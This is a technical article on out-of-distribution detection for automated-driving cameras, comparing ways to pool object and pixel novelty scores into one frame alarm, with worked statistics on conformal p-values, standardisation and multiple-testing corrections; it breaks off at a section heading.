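# Turning per-object and per-pixel novelty scores into one alarm per camera frame

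## What a frame-level novelty alarm has to decide

A frame-level novelty alarm is a component of an automated vehicle's perception system. It takes one camera image, called a frame, and returns yes if the frame shows something unlike the training data of the vehicle's neural networks. Vehicles need such an alarm because a network returns an answer for every input, even for kinds of input that were not in its training data, and often does so with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier trained only on images of road users such as pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists. Given an image of a deer, it may return "car" with high confidence. Researchers call inputs of the kinds found in the training data in-distribution, and all others out-of-distribution or novel.

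Many detection methods for driving score individual objects or pixels rather than whole frames. In a street image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the format of Cityscapes (a dataset of mostly German city scenes for training and testing perception networks), an object detector might draw boxes around 40 cars, pedestrians and cyclists. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or building. Each box and each pixel can then get a novelty score, which is higher the less it resembles the training data, giving 40 object scores and about 2.1 million pixel scores. Braking is a single decision for the whole vehicle, so the designer must choose how to combine these scores into the one number that triggers it.

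### What the alarm sets off

An alarm can make the vehicle slow down, hand over to a driver or a backup system, or store the frame for later study. Nitsch and colleagues want detection to trigger a safe fallback mode, so that the vehicle doesn't have to drive overcautiously the rest of the time. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitoring architecture for automated vehicles. When its anomaly monitor finds objects outside the training distribution, the vehicle switches perception to a deterministic path that uses no AI and records the sensor data and perception results for retraining.

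False alarms do much more harm in some of these uses than in others. A needless recording takes up storage, while needless braking disturbs passengers and may endanger the car behind. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states the general requirement that a safety monitor should make the system safer without making it less available, and so should intervene only when necessary.

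### Rejecting single pixels and boxes

A different use of novelty scores is to throw out individual predictions and keep the rest. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, did this for the pixels of a segmentation network. Their score is the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. For a feature vector $z$ (the list of numbers with which a network represents a pixel or an object) and a class $c$, the distance is

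$$d_c(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the training features of class $c$ and $\Sigma_c$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how far they spread in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma_c$ turns distances into units of that spread. If the features of cars have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, an offset of 1 from the mean counts as half a unit along the first axis and as two units along the second.

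The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class, $\min_c d_c(z)$, or to the class that the network predicts. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the nearest-class version for image classifiers, with one covariance matrix for all classes. Henriksson's group used the predicted class and a separate matrix for each class. A density score is $-\log p(z)$, the negative log-likelihood of the feature under a probability model $p$, such as a mixture of Gaussians, fitted to the training features. If $p$ is a single Gaussian, this equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank objects in the same order.

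Henriksson and colleagues took three networks trained on Cityscapes and fitted the Gaussians to the output vectors of correctly classified training pixels, using up to a million pixels per class. They then accepted a pixel's label only if its distance was below a threshold. Risk here is one minus the intersection over union (the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class, divided by the area they cover together), and coverage is the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction. A stricter threshold should lower risk but also reduce coverage. Their trial requirement was at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage.

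On the 500 Cityscapes validation images, all three networks passed and kept 98 to 99% of the pixels. On KITTI-360, from Karlsruhe, coverage at 15% risk ranged from 46 to 98%, depending on the network and the part of the dataset. On BDD100K, from the United States and Israel, it fell below 1% for every network, so the test had to discard nearly every pixel to reach that risk. Even the best network could keep half of the pixels there only at a risk of 28.6%. The datasets also differ in cameras and labelling habits, so unfamiliar streets may not explain the whole drop.

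These figures are also a best case, because the thresholds ran from the smallest to the largest distance within each image, and a moving vehicle could not set thresholds this way. For one network, stricter thresholds sometimes raised the risk because they removed correct pixels first.

Rejecting a prediction leaves part of the scene unlabeled, and an object may still be there. Henriksson and colleagues say that discarding a prediction does not remove the danger, and that the vehicle should proceed with caution. The pixel test does not determine when the vehicle as a whole should do so. One could use the rejected share of the image as a frame score, but an unknown animal 30 pixels wide and 60 high fills less than 0.1% of a Cityscapes frame, so rejecting all its pixels would barely change the score.

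A test on boxes is coarser than one on pixels but still local. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares each detected box with familiar boxes of similar size. In its example, a detector labels a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, and the test places the box among the most unusual 0.2% of its comparison group. In a frame with 40 boxes, a planner could treat that one as an unknown obstacle and handle the other 39 as before. A frame-level alarm can't single out one box in this way, and any of the 40 boxes could trigger it falsely.

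An alarm could also test the whole image at once, without scoring pixels or objects first. In *SupLID*, Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025) consider this too coarse for driving, because most pixels in a road scene are familiar and the unusual object may occupy only a small fraction of the image. An alarm that starts from pixel or object scores at least has the small object among its inputs, and the score map still shows where the novelty is.

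### Turning many scores into one

A pooling rule turns all novelty scores in a frame into one number. The scores are $s_1,\dots,s_n$, or $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ in descending order, and object or region $i$ covers $a_i$ pixels. The last column of the table shows each rule's result for an invented frame with 39 familiar objects, each scoring 2 and covering 10,000 pixels, and one novel object that scores 12 and covers 400 pixels.

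| Pooling rule | Formula | Invented frame |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | 12 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$ | 2.25 |
| Sum | $\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$ | 90 |
| Top-k (here k = 5) | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}$ | 4 |
| Area-weighted | $\sum_i a_i s_i \,/\, \sum_i a_i$ | 2.01 |

For pixel maps, engineers often set k as a percentage of the pixels. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026), which compares rules for segmentation maps from medicine, street scenes and other fields, calls this version the above-quantile average. Its area-weighted rule takes the mean score of each predicted class except background and weights it by the class's pixel count. If the background were included, the result would be the plain mean over all pixels.

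### One strange object or a strange scene

A frame can be novel because it contains one unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar scene (local novelty) or because something like fog or a new city moves most of its scores a little (a scene-wide shift). *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) puts changes of location, weather and time of day on a separate level from unknown objects. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines the same split by probability. A new object makes part of the image improbable under the training data while the whole remains plausible, whereas a change of weather makes the whole image improbable although everything in it belongs to a known class.

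The two cases favor different pooling rules. If the familiar scores among the 40 objects vary independently around 2 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 40 such scores has a standard deviation of only 0.16. Fog that adds 0.5 to every score raises the mean by 0.5, more than three of those standard deviations. One novel object with a score of 12 raises it by about 0.25, which ordinary scatter could easily produce.

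Taking the maximum reverses the order. The highest of 40 familiar scores averages about 4.2, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. Fog shifts it by about one standard deviation, so a foggy frame is hard to tell from an ordinary one, whereas the novel object lifts it to 12. The maximum does not use the other 39 scores, and the only evidence for fog is that the scores shift together. Detections in a real image depend on each other, as Lee and colleagues note in setting up their box test, so the standard deviation of the mean is larger than 0.16.

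The arithmetic also assumes that fog raises the scores, which is not always true of real scores. Schmidt and colleagues tried to tell Cityscapes frames from frames with other weather, countries or cameras by averaging the pixel uncertainty of two segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random novel frame scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is chance. It fell below 50% in seven of ten comparisons, and was 9.5% for U3HS on Indian roads. They attribute the failure partly to averaging, which hides spatial patterns, and partly to uncertainty outputs that suit small local anomalies. The 9.5% result points more to the second cause, because averaging that only blurred a signal would give an AUROC near 50%, and the Indian frames reliably got lower uncertainty than the Cityscapes frames.

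A density score did far better in the same comparison. It averages the network's features over the frame, then scores the result once. Its AUROC was 99% or more on four of the five datasets, though some of that performance may come from detecting a different camera. On Cityscapes images with added fog, it reached 84.5%.

A scene-wide shift can also hide a local novelty. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) added smog, colour shifts and blur to a set of 30 street images that contain pasted-in foreign objects. At the threshold that catches 95% of the novel pixels, the detector PEBAL flagged 1.5% of the familiar pixels before the change and 97% after it. The set is small and the corruption artificial, and some scores are less sensitive to such changes. When Schmidt's group added light fog to images of obstacles on the road, the share of familiar pixels flagged at the 95% threshold rose from 26% to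 45% for U3HS but stayed near 16% for Prior2Former.

Gao and colleagues respond by checking for the two kinds of novelty separately. They first compare the mean and spread of each layer's activations on the current image with the values from training, and convert the difference into a probability that the whole scene has shifted. The network's normalisation then adapts to the image in proportion to that probability, and a second stage briefly retrains part of the network on its own pixel scores. With both stages, PEBAL's 97% fell to 2.9%. Schmidt's group likewise runs one branch for unknown objects and another for the scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also calls for monitors that detect both single novel inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. Designs with two branches produce two results per frame, which must still be combined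 into one alarm.

### Measuring hits and false alarms

Testing an alarm requires labeled frames, and the labels depend on what the alarm is for. For local novelty, a frame counts as novel if it contains at least one novel object. For scene-wide shift, the boundary between normal and novel is less obvious. Schmidt and colleagues detected their lightest fog poorly, with an AUROC of 68%, and their densest fog almost perfectly. Prior2Former's segmentation quality was still 75.8% in the lightest fog, compared with 68.5% in the densest. If a frame with light fog is labeled novel, missing it counts as an error but may matter little for driving.

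Let $S$ be the pooled score and $t$ the threshold above which the alarm goes off. The frame-level detection rate is the share of novel frames with $S>t$, and the frame-level false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution frames with $S>t$. Raising $t$ lowers both. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give either rate at a particular threshold.

Papers set the threshold for FPR95 in two ways. In the first convention, the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution cases, and FPR95 is the share of novel cases that it also accepts. The box test of Lee, Park and Kang follows this convention, as in effect does the 2018 paper on the Mahalanobis score, which treats in-distribution as the positive class. In the second, the threshold catches 95% of novel cases, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution cases that it flags. Gao's 1.5% and 97% follow the second convention.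 An FPR95 of 20% therefore means that one in five novel cases is missed under the first convention, but that one in five in-distribution cases raises a false alarm under the second.

A current whole-frame alarm shows how much this matters. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) predicts whether a laser-based (LiDAR) detector has missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. The sensor is not a camera and the missed object need not be novel, but the output is still one yes or no per frame. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss. The best version had an AUROC of 70.4%. At the threshold that caught 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised the alarm on 75.9% of the other frames, giving roughly 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. Under the first convention, the same monitor would miss more than half of the bad frames, since it catches 50% of them only at a false-alarm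 rate of 23.9%.

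## Putting object and pixel scores on a common scale

A pooling rule treats a score of 12 as the same evidence wherever it occurs in the frame. However, the distance scores of familiar objects depend on box size and on whether the image border cuts the object off, and the typical score of a familiar pixel differs between classes such as road and train. If small boxes get larger distances even when they contain ordinary cars, the maximum score in a frame will usually come from a small box.

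Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented numbers. Familiar small boxes have distances around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, familiar large boxes have distances around 0 with the same spread, and novel boxes of either size have distances 2 higher. If half of the boxes are small, a single threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar boxes is 11.28. It flags 10% of the familiar small boxes and almost no large boxes, familiar or novel. Comparing each box only with boxes of its own size raises the AUROC from 71% to 92%.

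Taking the maximum of these raw distances would work even worse. In a frame with 20 familiar boxes of each size, the highest distance is about 11.9 on average, so a novel large box at 2 would leave the frame score unchanged. This is an inference from the box-level example, since Lee's group judged single boxes and did not pool them into a frame score. In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning inside image classifiers. They convert each channel's response into a p-value before combining channels, because the raw responses have different distributions.

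### How PLUM levels box scores

Lee and colleagues' method, PLUM, works on the boxes of an already trained detector and needs no examples of novel objects. It uses features from the last backbone stage, the deepest layer before those used only to find and name the known classes. Training on the known classes can remove from later layers the information that distinguishes an unknown animal from a horse. In a detector with the common ResNet-50 backbone, this stage gives 2,048 values at each image position. PLUM samples them on a 7 by 7 grid inside the box and averages the 49 samples into one feature vector. It then divides the vector by its length to get $z$, which keeps the vector's direction but not its overall strength.

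To learn what familiar features look like, PLUM runs the detector on its own training images and computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the features for each predicted class $c$. All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, which PLUM shrinks towards a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma_0+\rho\,m\,I$$

Here $m$ is the average variance over the 2,048 feature dimensions, and a standard formula computes the weight $\rho$ from the data. Without shrinkage, some directions would have a variance estimate close to zero by chance, and the inverse matrix would magnify small offsets along them. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) reports a simulation in which the AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance fell to about 50% with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points per class. A score based on the local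 density of training points stayed above 80% on the same data, so familiar and novel points could still be told apart.

The raw score of box $b$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to the nearest class mean, with covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$. PLUM then sorts the boxes into eight strata, using four size levels and whether the box touches the image border. The size levels are divided where the square root of the box area is 112, 224 and 448 pixels in the network's input image. Distances still change with size inside a stratum, so PLUM fits a straight line in the logarithm of the area to the distances in each stratum and subtracts it to get the residual $r(b)$.

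The last step ranks this residual among those of $n$ familiar reference boxes from the same stratum, $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$p(b)=\frac{1+\left|\{i: r_i\ge r(b)\}\right|}{n+1}$$

If 19 of 999 reference boxes have a residual at least as high as that of the box being scored, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Half of the training images provide the class statistics, a quarter provide the lines, and the remaining quarter provide the reference boxes.

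A designer who wants higher values for more novel boxes can pool $-\log_{10}p$ instead. The giraffe that the detector labeled a horse had a p-value of 0.002, which becomes 2.7, while a real horse's p-value of 0.92 becomes 0.04.

### False alarms in each stratum

Lee and colleagues tested the method on detectors trained on BDD100K and on PASCAL-VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. The novel boxes came from MS-COCO and OpenImages photographs that contain no object of a known class. The table compares four null distributions (how the score is distributed when nothing novel is present) for the same backbone distance. False alarms are given as the lowest and highest share of familiar boxes flagged in any stratum at a nominal level of 5%, and AUROC is the average over MS-COCO and OpenImages.

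| Each box ranked among | BDD100K false alarms | BDD100K AUROC | PASCAL-VOC false alarms | PASCAL-VOC AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 0.0–36.6% | 94.4% | 0.05–20.1% | 74.2% |
| Boxes of the same size level | 3.4–36.2% | 96.2% | 2.5–6.3% | 91.8% |
| Same size level and border contact | 2.6–5.3% | 95.9% | 0.8–7.4% | 91.8% |
| Same, after subtracting the line | 2.6–5.8% | 96.3% | 0.8–7.5% | 93.0% |

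With one null distribution for all boxes, the test flagged more than a third of the familiar boxes in one BDD100K stratum and almost none in another. Stratifying by size alone barely lowered the worst rate on BDD100K, so the strata also had to separate boxes at the image border. The overall false-alarm rate stays near 5% in every case, because stratifying only spreads the same number of false alarms more evenly. This should help a frame-level maximum, since familiar boxes at the border would set it less often.

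Ranking keeps the order of boxes within a stratum, so the increase from 74.2% to 91.8% on PASCAL-VOC comes entirely from comparisons between strata. On BDD100K, the full method gained only 1.9 points of AUROC, but it cut the share of novel boxes missed from 38.8% to 19.1% at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar boxes.

Uneven scales can also lead a designer to choose the wrong score. On PASCAL-VOC with one null distribution, distances on the detector's class outputs had an AUROC of 78.0%, compared with 74.2% for distances on the backbone. After levelling, the class outputs fell to 76.9% and the backbone rose to 93.0%.

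Levelling does not always raise the AUROC. With another detector, Deformable DETR, it lowered the BDD100K result from 95.8% to 94.4%. Only 2.7% of the familiar boxes touched the image border, compared with about a third of the novel ones, so border contact alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 65%. Boxes at the border also tend to have large distances whatever they contain. Under a single null distribution, those distances count as evidence of novelty, but ranking within strata removes this effect. Losing it probably does not matter for driving, because the novel boxes came from ordinary photographs, in which objects often fill the picture. An unknown animal on the road is not especially likely to touch the edge of the frame.

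The use of photographs raises a wider doubt about the AUROCs, because a score might reflect the kind of image rather than the object in it. To check this, Lee's group placed boxes of the same sizes on background, away from any detection. If a score doesn't depend on the source of the image, comparing background boxes from familiar and novel images should give an AUROC of 50%. PLUM was within 6 points of that in three of the four pairings, including both with BDD100K. It reached 73.5% with PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, so part of its success in that pairing comes from the images themselves. SAFE, a competing method that trains a small network on backbone features, was more than 43 points from 50% in both BDD100K pairings.

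The false-alarm rates on BDD100K are therefore the more useful result for a driving alarm, since they come from real street images. This benchmark does not test how well PLUM finds an unknown object within a street scene.

### What the false-alarm guarantee requires

Statisticians call this kind of rank a conformal p-value. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new familiar box and the $n$ reference boxes could swap places without changing the probabilities. The new box is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. This implies the first proposition of Lee and colleagues, that within each stratum a familiar box has at most a 5% probability of getting a p-value of 5% or less. The same holds for any other level and any score, although a poor score still detects few novel objects.

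Their second proposition does not need the assumption. It shows that the false-alarm rate can exceed the chosen level by at most $\delta$. This is the largest amount, across high score thresholds, by which the share of new familiar boxes above the threshold exceeds the share of reference boxes above it. For levels up to 10% on BDD100K, $\delta$ reached 49.1 percentage points with one null distribution and 5.2 with PLUM.

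Exchangeability can fail in several ways on the road. Haroush and colleagues point out that a network's training images are not exchangeable with new ones, because the network has adapted to them, so they take the references for their final p-value from separate validation images. PLUM uses training images throughout. When Lee's group checked 93 combinations of detector, dataset, stratum and level on validation images, 23 had fewer false alarms than exchangeable references would allow for, and none had more. But those validation images came from the same dataset as the training images. The pixel test from Henriksson's group worked on Cityscapes but rejected nearly everything on BDD100K, which suggests that a new city and camera can break exchangeability.

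Video adds another difficulty because successive observations in a time series depend on each other, which violates exchangeability (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*). If a parked van appears in 50 consecutive frames, its 50 boxes add little more information to the reference set than one box would.

Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that a user with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. How much the false-alarm rate varies between sets depends on $n$. In the BDD100K stratum of the largest boxes away from the border, which has 68 references, the rate at a nominal 5% averages 4.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In the stratum of the smallest such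 boxes, which has 44,333 references, the standard deviation is 0.1 points. Bates and colleagues offer corrected p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, but the correction can reduce the number of detections. They also show that the p-values of boxes ranked against the same references have a slight correlation of $1/(n+2)$.

### Standardising pixel scores by class or position

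PLUM scores only boxes that the detector draws with enough confidence, so an animal that the detector misses gets no score. Pixel scores cover the whole image, but they also have a scale problem. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied the maximum logit, which is the highest of a segmentation network's raw class outputs at a pixel. A low value suggests novelty. The paper found that each predicted class has its own range of values, so an unknown object labeled as road can have a higher maximum logit than a familiar train.

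Their remedy subtracts the mean of the predicted class and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on training images:

$$S=\frac{L-\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum logit, $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $-S$ is the novelty score. Suppose that $L$ averages 20 on road pixels and 10 on train pixels, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. The network labels a dog as road with a maximum logit of 14, while a pixel on a real train gets 10. The dog looks more familiar than the train on the raw scale, but after standardisation the dog has a novelty score of 3 and the train a score of 0.

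On the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which show real obstacles on roads, standardisation alone raised the AUROC from 92.0% to 96.5%. At the threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, it cut the share of familiar pixels flagged from 38.1% to 15.5%. Two further steps, which deal with high scores along object edges and with isolated pixels, lowered that share only to 14.5%. Standardisation added less than a millisecond per image. Because the images are driving scenes with small obstacles, these results carry over more directly than most. But 15.5% of a frame with 2.1 million pixels is still about 325,000 flagged pixels, so a frame alarm needs a much stricter threshold or a pooling rule that tolerates many high scores.

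Classes whose scores have the same mean and standard deviation can still differ in their extreme scores, which determine the frame maximum. If the scores of one class follow a normal distribution, about 135 of 100,000 familiar pixels exceed a standardised score of 3. With a Laplace distribution, which has the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, about 720 do. The class with heavier tails would then set the frame maximum more often. Ranking each pixel's score among those of familiar pixels in its predicted class would correct for this difference as well, given enough reference pixels.

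If the predicted class is wrong, a familiar pixel is compared with the wrong group. Haroush and colleagues derive how such errors affect false alarms in image classifiers. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a 5% test against the predicted class guarantees only that false alarms stay below 14.5%, which is 5% of the correct cases plus all of the errors. They restore the 5% limit by computing a p-value for every class and using the highest, so the test flags an input only if it is unusual for all of them. PLUM similarly avoids relying on the test box's predicted class by using the distance to the nearest class mean.

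Comparison groups can also be based on position in the image. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2023) calibrates segmentation networks by collecting, from reference images, scores for how badly a label fits the prediction. It groups nearby pixel positions whose score distributions look alike, a compromise between a separate distribution for every position and a single one for the whole image. Its purpose is to give each pixel a reliable set of possible labels, so novelty detection would be a new use. The method seems well suited to a fixed forward camera, since sky, horizon and road occupy roughly the same places in each frame. With 1,000 reference images, a single position has 1,000 scores and a group of 500 positions has 500,000, although neighbouring pixels in one image largely repeat each other.

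### The smallest possible p-value

Ranks lose information about how extreme a score is. A box that scores higher than all $n$ references gets a p-value of $1/(n+1)$, whether it exceeds them slightly or by a factor of ten. The two BDD100K strata with the largest boxes have 68 and 97 references, so their p-values cannot fall below 1.45% and 1.02%. At a level of 1%, PLUM therefore cannot flag any box in either stratum. Large boxes often belong to nearby objects, which a system that makes braking decisions particularly needs to flag.

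Taking the maximum novelty, which is now the smallest p-value, makes the limit much tighter. If a frame has 40 boxes and at most 1% of familiar frames may cause an alarm, dividing that 1% by the number of boxes gives each box a p-value threshold of 0.025%. A p-value that low requires at least 3,999 references in the box's stratum. In the BDD100K experiment of Lee and colleagues, only the stratum of the smallest boxes away from the border has that many. The next largest has 3,414, so a novel object in any of the other seven strata could never trigger the alarm in such a frame.

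The limit also brings back some of the unevenness that ranking had removed. A box that scores above every reference gets a p-value of 0.002% in the largest stratum and 1.4% in the smallest. In a frame of 40 familiar boxes with independent p-values, the lowest p-value is 1.4% or less about 44% of the time, so even the highest possible score for a large box would not make its frame stand out from ordinary ones.

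One remedy is to draw the p-value at random between 0 and $1/(n+1)$ when a score exceeds all $n$ references, which keeps the guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) object in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* that an unlucky draw can then make the method miss a true anomaly. With 68 references and a level of 0.025%, even the most extreme box would have only a 1.7% chance of being flagged.

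They prefer to fit a smooth curve to the reference scores by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each score and adds them up. The p-value is the area under this curve beyond the new score, and it can be arbitrarily small. In their experiments, this method recovered detections where plain ranks made none. However, it loses the finite-sample guarantee, because beyond the highest reference score the p-value depends on the assumed shape and width of the bell curves. With 68 reference boxes, a score four widths above the highest one could get a p-value near one in two million, but 68 boxes are hardly enough data to support such a small value.

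Adapting the references to current conditions also makes the p-values coarser. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference boxes come from rainy drives, and in rain each of them gets a weight of 19 while the rest keep a weight of 1. The rainy boxes then account for half of the total weight, but the smallest possible p-value for a new rainy box rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Merging strata would enlarge the reference sets. On BDD100K, however, merging boxes at the border with others of the same size left one group of boxes with a false-alarm rate of 36.2%. Using more reference images would avoid that trade-off, but the largest boxes away from the border would need about 59 times as many images as Lee's group used.

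## Pooling object scores when the number of objects varies

A box's p-value or standardised score shows how unusual that box is among familiar ones. The alarm must pool the scores of all the boxes in a frame, and their number changes with the traffic. *Towards Rapid Prototyping and Comparability in Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 labelled objects per clear-daytime BDD100K frame in its random samples, against 2.4 per PASCAL-VOC photograph. An empty country road may produce no boxes, and a busy crossing 40 or more. A threshold that suits one of these scenes can fail badly in the other, and how it fails depends on the pooling rule.

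### The maximum in crowded frames

Suppose a threshold flags 1% of familiar boxes. If the boxes are independent, all $n$ stay below it with probability $0.99^n$, so a maximum rule flags a familiar frame with probability $1-0.99^n$. The same threshold therefore flags 4.9% of familiar frames with 5 objects and 33% of those with 40.

To keep the frame-level false-alarm rate at $\alpha$, the designer solves $1-(1-q)^n=\alpha$ for the per-box rate $q$:

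$$q=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, recommend it for independent p-values and recommend the Bonferroni correction when the dependence is unknown, which sets $q=\alpha/n$. Bonferroni works under any dependence because the probability that at least one box exceeds the threshold is never more than the sum of the boxes' individual probabilities. For 40 objects and a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, Šidák gives 0.0251% per box and Bonferroni 0.0250%. If the boxes are independent, Bonferroni would flag 0.995% of familiar frames instead of 1%, so an engineer loses almost nothing by using it.

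The correction reduces detection of novel objects much more than the choice between the two formulas does. The table assumes that familiar scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score of one novel object follows the same distribution shifted to a mean of 3.5.

| Boxes in frame | Familiar frames flagged at 1% per box | Per-box rate for 1% per frame | Score threshold | Frames with the novel object flagged |
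|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2.33 | 88% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.201% | 2.88 | 74% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.050% | 3.29 | 59% |
| 40 | 33% | 0.025% | 3.48 | 51% |

The same animal would therefore set off the alarm 88% of the time on an empty road and 51% of the time in heavy traffic. Each additional familiar car makes the animal slightly harder to detect.

A designer could instead keep one threshold for all frames and accept more false alarms in crowded ones. If half of the frames have 5 boxes and half have 40, a per-box false-alarm rate of about 0.045% produces false alarms in 1% of frames on average, with 0.2% in quiet frames and 1.8% in crowded ones. The novel object triggers the alarm in about 57% of frames of either kind, compared with 74% of quiet frames and 51% of crowded ones under the Šidák correction. However, almost 90% of the false alarms come from crowded streets. This matters if the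 alarm causes braking, because another car is probably close behind on those streets.

### Sum, mean and top-k

The sum depends even more directly on the number of objects. If each familiar object scores 2, a frame with five of them scores 10 and a frame with 40 scores 80. A frame with four familiar objects and a novel one that scores 12 totals only 20, so it ranks as far less novel than a crowded street where every object is familiar.

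Subtracting the average familiar score from each box removes most of this effect, because the expected sum is then zero for any number of boxes. The standard deviation of the sum still grows with the number of boxes $n$, and equals $\sqrt n$ for independent scores of unit variance. A threshold of 5.2 gives 1% false alarms with 5 boxes but about 21% with 40.

The mean has the opposite problem. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$, so it varies most in frames with few boxes. A threshold of 0.37 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% with 40 boxes, about 21% with 5 and 36% with a single box. A threshold calibrated in city traffic, where frames contain many boxes, would therefore give more false alarms on country roads, where they contain few.

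Dividing the centred sum by $\sqrt n$, or equivalently multiplying the centred mean by $\sqrt n$, keeps the standard deviation at 1 for every $n$, so the false-alarm rate is the same in all frames. However, familiar objects still dilute the evidence from a single novel one. The object with a shift of 3.5 moves the rescaled mean by $3.5/\sqrt n$, and the alarm detects it 88% of the time when it is alone, 22% of the time among 5 boxes and 4% among 40. *Evaluating Zero-cost Active Learning for Object Detection* (Probst, Raza and Rodner, 2022) describes the same effect with faces. If a detector recognises faces confidently and confuses everything else, an image with several faces gets a low mean uncertainty even when it also contains objects that the detector handles badly.

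Unlike the maximum, top-k pooling protects against a single bad box. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) warn in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* that the maximum is prone to outliers because one position in the image determines the whole score. A reflection that the detector mistakes for a car could trigger an alarm by itself under the maximum, but with $k=5$ its excess score counts for only a fifth as much. Top-k pooling reduces the excess score of a real novel object in the same way.

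A fixed $k$ also makes the frame score sensitive to the number of boxes. With independent standard normal scores, the five highest of 40 average about 1.6, while the five highest of 5 average 0 because they include every box. The expected maximum rises less, from about 1.2 with 5 boxes to 2.2 with 40. Setting $k$ as a percentage of the boxes reduces the growth. At 12.5%, the rule takes the highest of 8 boxes and averages the five highest of 40, with expected values of about 1.4 and 1.6. It therefore equals the maximum in frames with few boxes, but as the number of boxes increases, it averages a novel object with a growing number of familiar ones. A fixed $k$ also requires a rule for frames with fewer than $k$ boxes. Averaging the available boxes gives the mean, while filling the gaps with zeros weakens a high score.

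Frames with no detections need a separate rule. Brust, Käding and Denzler (2018), in *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection*, pooled the uncertainty of detections by sum, mean and maximum, and gave an image with no detections a score of zero under all three. Zero is the natural value of an empty sum, and it also works for the maximum because their scores cannot be negative. They call it arbitrary for the mean, since an average over no detections is undefined.

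With standardised novelty scores, zero is also a poor value for the maximum when a frame has no boxes. Zero is the average score of a familiar box, so an empty frame would rank above a frame whose only car scores −0.5. On the scale $-\log_{10}p$, zero is the lowest possible score and so represents the least evidence of novelty. An empty frame can still mean an open road, dense fog or a failed detector, and these call for different reactions. The alarm could report "no boxes" as a separate result and leave the decision to a monitor that uses the whole image.

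### One strong shift or many weak ones

When every frame has 40 boxes, the sum and the mean raise alarms on the same frames, and only the pattern of novelty matters. The example again uses independent normal scores with unit variance and a frame-level false-alarm rate of 1%.

For the maximum, the threshold is 3.48. An object whose score is shifted by 3.5 exceeds it with probability 50.8%, and the small chance that one of the other 39 objects exceeds it raises the detection rate to 51%. The mean has a standard deviation of 0.158 and a threshold of $2.33\times0.158=0.368$. The shifted object raises the expected mean by only $3.5/40=0.088$, so the alarm goes off in 4% of such frames.

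Now suppose all 40 scores shift by 0.5, as in the earlier fog example. The mean catches 80% of these frames, but the maximum catches 6% because each box has only a 0.14% chance of exceeding 3.48.

Top-5 pooling falls between the mean and the maximum. The single object raises the average of the five highest scores by about 0.45, and the common shift from fog raises it by exactly 0.5. By an approximate calculation, top-5 pooling detects roughly 20% of frames in both cases, which is better than the mean for the single object and better than the maximum for the fog.

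### When theory favours the maximum or a sum

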